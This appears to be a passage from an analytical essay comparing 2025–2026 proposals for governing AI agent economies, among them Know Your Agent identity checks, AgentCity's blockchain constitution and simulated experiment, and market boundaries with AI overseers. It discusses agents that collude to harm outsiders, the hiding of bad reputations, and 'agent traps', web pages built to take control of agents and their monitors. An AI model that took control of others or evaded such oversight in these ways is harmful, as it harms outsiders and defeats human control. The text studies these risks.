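A revised version, *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026), adds rules that software can check before an agent acts, and arrangements for an agent's record and penalties to follow it between networks. The proposed system is still a design. One of the paper's examples of emerging identity technology is ERC-42424, an inheritance standard that Hu and Fangting invented as fiction.

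The revision also gives more attention to courts, because human judges are too slow for agents that act in milliseconds. Its model is Kleros, an online court that recruits jurors from the public and enforces their rulings through smart contracts. In an early test, Kleros asked people to submit pictures of dogs to a list and offered a reward to anyone who slipped in a picture that clearly showed a cat. One user got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list and claimed the reward. Kleros argued that it didn't show the cat clearly enough, and the jurors agreed.

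Chaffer and colleagues present the case as a success for open argument over what a rule means, although they say the picture was unambiguously of a cat. The case is less reassuring as a model for agents, because the organisation behind the court was a party to the dispute and won, and because the ruling depended on human jurors, who slow the process down.

Compulsory insurance may be hard to buy as well. The same paper reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted terms excluding any use of AI from several kinds of liability cover. Some specialist firms, however, are moving into AI cover, and one start-up, AIUC, offers policies of up to $50 million.

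### Know Your Agent

Under ERC-8004, a cheat can buy a good reputation. A non-transferable certificate would prevent this, but Omar could still abandon a bad reputation by moving the agent's software, memory and money to a new wallet and registering it as a newcomer. To prevent that, the register would have to link both entries to the same person.

Chaffer proposes "Know Your Agent" rules, modelled on banks' "Know Your Customer" checks. Each agent would have an identity that others can verify, a record of its behaviour, and rules written into its code. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) turns the idea into five checks for a financial firm. Among other things, the firm should find out which legal person is ultimately behind an agent, what the agent may do, and who can pause it if something goes wrong.

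These checks would link the agent to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They would be less useful for predicting how the agent will behave. *Dissociative Identity* argues that the comparison with bank customers is incomplete, because a reputation is useful only if behaviour is continuous under the same name. If Omar replaces the agent's model overnight, the agent keeps its name and five-year record but may trade differently in the morning. Omar could also pay a cousin to register the next agent.

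Honest people would lose some privacy because of the checks. Suppose a nurse uses an agent to publish reports of unsafe staffing at her hospital. If every website the agent visits can see her name, her employer might learn from any of them that she is the source. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that agents should be able to browse anonymously because the people they act for can, though it accepts that agents will need some form of identification.

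*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise for a national identity system in China. A person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it in a separate step. The system ties every agent to a verified person but hides that person's identity from the platforms the agent uses.

This would protect the nurse from the websites, but not from whoever can reconnect the agent to her name. If nobody could do that, the victims of a fraudulent agent couldn't find its owner. Her protection therefore depends on who may uncover a name and on what grounds. A rule that requires a judge's order in each case would protect her much more than one that lets officials look whenever they like, especially if she works in a state hospital.

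A narrower rule would do less damage. The law could require identification from agents that hold other people's money or rent large numbers of servers, and exempt agents that only publish text. The nurse could then stay anonymous, but Omar could not. Some harmful agents would also stay anonymous, including those that spread false accusations.

The technical groundwork is unfinished. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no standard that covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) offers one design for a register. It is a draft for the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, dated October 2026 and due to expire in April 2027.

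It is also unclear who would be in charge. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, contrasts a future in which large platforms set the rules for agents with one in which open protocols let an agent carry its identity from place to place. In the first, a company that closed an agent's account might also erase the agent's identity.

### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, address the problem that when agents with different owners work together, no single owner can see what the whole group is doing. They propose a constitution, stored on a blockchain, under which agents make the rules, software carries them out and people judge the results.

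Suppose 100 agents with different owners want to translate a school textbook. At least five of them must sponsor a plan for dividing up the chapters. After a debate, the agents rank all the competing plans, and at least 60 agents must take part. The plan that wins the most head-to-head comparisons becomes a smart contract with budgets, deadlines and quality standards, if it passes an automatic check against the constitution.

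The "laws" that agents make are therefore closer to work contracts. Agents can't amend the constitution or change how the system measures their performance. Each agent has one vote, so an owner who can afford deposits for 50 agents could cast 50 votes. Software looks for groups that vote suspiciously alike, but Ruan and Zhang concede that it may miss small or occasional alliances.

Agents then bid for the chapters, and software scores each bid:

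$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{reputation} \times \text{skill match} + 0.4 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{price}}{\text{budget}}\right)$$

Say the budget for a chapter is $100 and two agents match the job perfectly. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 asks for $80 and scores 0.62. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to ask for less than $20 to win. A separate rule caps any one agent's share of the work, at about 63% when 15 agents compete.

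Before anyone evaluates the translation, the winner must record a digital fingerprint of its work log so it can't rewrite the log later. Other software compares the agent's current and past behaviour and freezes the task if something looks wrong.

People make the judgements, and those who fund the economy decide its purpose. Every agent has a human owner on record, and any agent it creates has the same owner. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order penalties and amend the constitution. Penalties come out of the owner's deposit. The panel can see the contracts, votes and work logs, but not the agents' reasoning.

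Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment to test this. In each of 40 runs, 200 simulated agents share a pool of resources for 200 rounds and try to complete ten projects. Ten runs have no rules, ten have rules only in the agents' prompts, ten have smart contracts but no financial incentives, and ten have the full system. From the start, 15% of the agents are hostile. Halfway through, the researchers add ten free riders and five agents that vote as a bloc, remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that agents under the full system will complete more than 80% of the projects, and agents without rules less than 40%.

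When they published the design in April 2026, they had results only from a five-agent pilot, which showed only that the set-up was workable. Even a successful experiment would leave many questions unanswered. With ten runs of each version, it can reliably detect only very large differences. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human panel, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when judges hesitate, take bribes or are unavailable. It also includes no dishonest owners or outside attacks, and none of its 23 main predictions concerns anyone outside the simulated economy.

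### Every owner served, outsiders harmed

The last omission matters because Ruan and Zhang's central claim is about society. They argue that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will end up doing what people want. Chaffer and colleagues disagree in their March 2026 paper, because agents that each follow the rules can still do harm together, like the five that empty a lake of fish.

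A group can also harm outsiders while working exactly as its members intend. Suppose 100 local firms, such as gyms, dentists and plumbers, each own an agent that finds customers. The agents pass a law under which they share a list of 10,000 households and each may make one polite call a week to every household. The calls bring each firm an extra $500 a week, or $50,000 in total, but a household can receive 100 calls a week.

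One call is a trivial nuisance, equivalent to losing perhaps 10 cents. But each household now gets 100 calls a week, equivalent to losing $10, and the total loss for all the households is $100,000. The outsiders lose twice as much as the owners gain.

Every agent has done what its owner wanted and kept to the agreed limit. Ruan and Zhang could reply that reasonable owners would object to 100 calls a week, but a firm that stopped calling would give up $500 a week and spare each household just one of those calls. The human panel could ban the calls if it noticed them. It learns of problems from software alerts, signs of coordinated voting and its own reviews, but the design gives households no way to complain.

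The panel could write a limit on calls into the constitution, and that would work. But the limit would be a rule imposed from above to protect outsiders, and according to the theory, a well-aligned group of agents doesn't need such rules.

### Keeping agent markets apart

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, are more concerned in *Virtual Agent Economies* with keeping trouble among agents from spreading. They describe an agent economy by whether somebody planned it and by how "permeable" it is, meaning how easily it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a vast and permeable one to emerge by accident unless something changes. A crash among trading agents could then reach people's savings.

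One way to build a boundary is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents on a university campus trade electricity for credits, and each agent can exchange at most $10,000 worth of credits for dollars per day. If a faulty agent cheats others out of credits worth $1 million, it can exchange only 1% of them on the first day, which gives people time to freeze the rest. The limit doesn't help a laboratory that loses power that evening because the faulty agent emptied its account. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some harm will always be able to cross the boundary, because a completely sealed market would be useless.

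They also point out that no single party controls how permeable the boundary is, so one lax exchange could undo the limit.

Inside the market, AI overseers would watch every transaction and flag suspicious ones. A second automatic layer could place temporary holds on payments or accounts, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This is the most direct answer to the problem of speed, but it depends on accurate overseers. If agents make a million payments a day and the system wrongly holds 0.1% of them, it stops 1,000 honest payments daily. The overseers may also be manipulated. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", web pages built to take control of agents that read them, and these could also take control of an overseer that reads the same material.

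The proposed market is meant to be fair as well as stable. Each user's agent could start with the same amount of currency and bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would then prefer another user's share to their own. But better agents might bid more skilfully, and people without an agent would need another arrangement.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials on narrow problems, such as a campus energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles, before anyone builds such markets on a large scale. They report no trial of their own.

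### Three tests

The four proposals can be compared on whether they stop harm in time, give outsiders a say and reach agents that refuse to join.

| Proposal | Reaches an agent that refuses to join? | Stops harm in time? | Gives outsiders a voice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | Only where others demand its certificates | Sometimes, through automatic penalties | Yes, if they join the DAO |
| Know Your Agent | Only where others check identities | Only if the person responsible can stop the agent | No, but they may learn whom to complain to |
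| AgentCity | No | Sometimes, by freezing tasks | No |
| *Virtual Agent Economies* | Partly, if the law bans dealing with unregistered agents | Often, by holding payments inside the market | Only indirectly, through public bodies that help set goals |

All four do badly on the first test because, like the Ethereum standards, they rely on others to turn away agents that haven't joined. An exchange that demands a certificate has real power over Omar's agent but little over a phishing agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could forbid transactions with unregistered agents, but this ban would have the same gaps as compulsory A-corps.

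On the second test, a scheme can freeze only what it controls. Know Your Agent might have led the police to Marta sooner, but she still couldn't have switched off her holiday-flat agent. The check would have been more useful before the launch, when a hosting company could have asked who could pause the agent and refused to run it when the answer was nobody.

ETHOS does best on the third test because it gives civil society groups and users a place in the DAO. But most people who get unwanted calls will never have heard of the DAO, and those who join may have little influence compared with experts and members with high reputations. A right to complain would be more useful to them than a vote, especially if a complaint could suspend an agent's payments.

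Complaints would need limits too. If they were free, rival firms could use them to freeze each other's agents. A $100 deposit would discourage that, but it would also discourage someone an agent had cheated out of $50. A public body could bring cases on behalf of many people, as consumer regulators do, but that would restore some of the central authority that ETHOS and AgentCity try to avoid.
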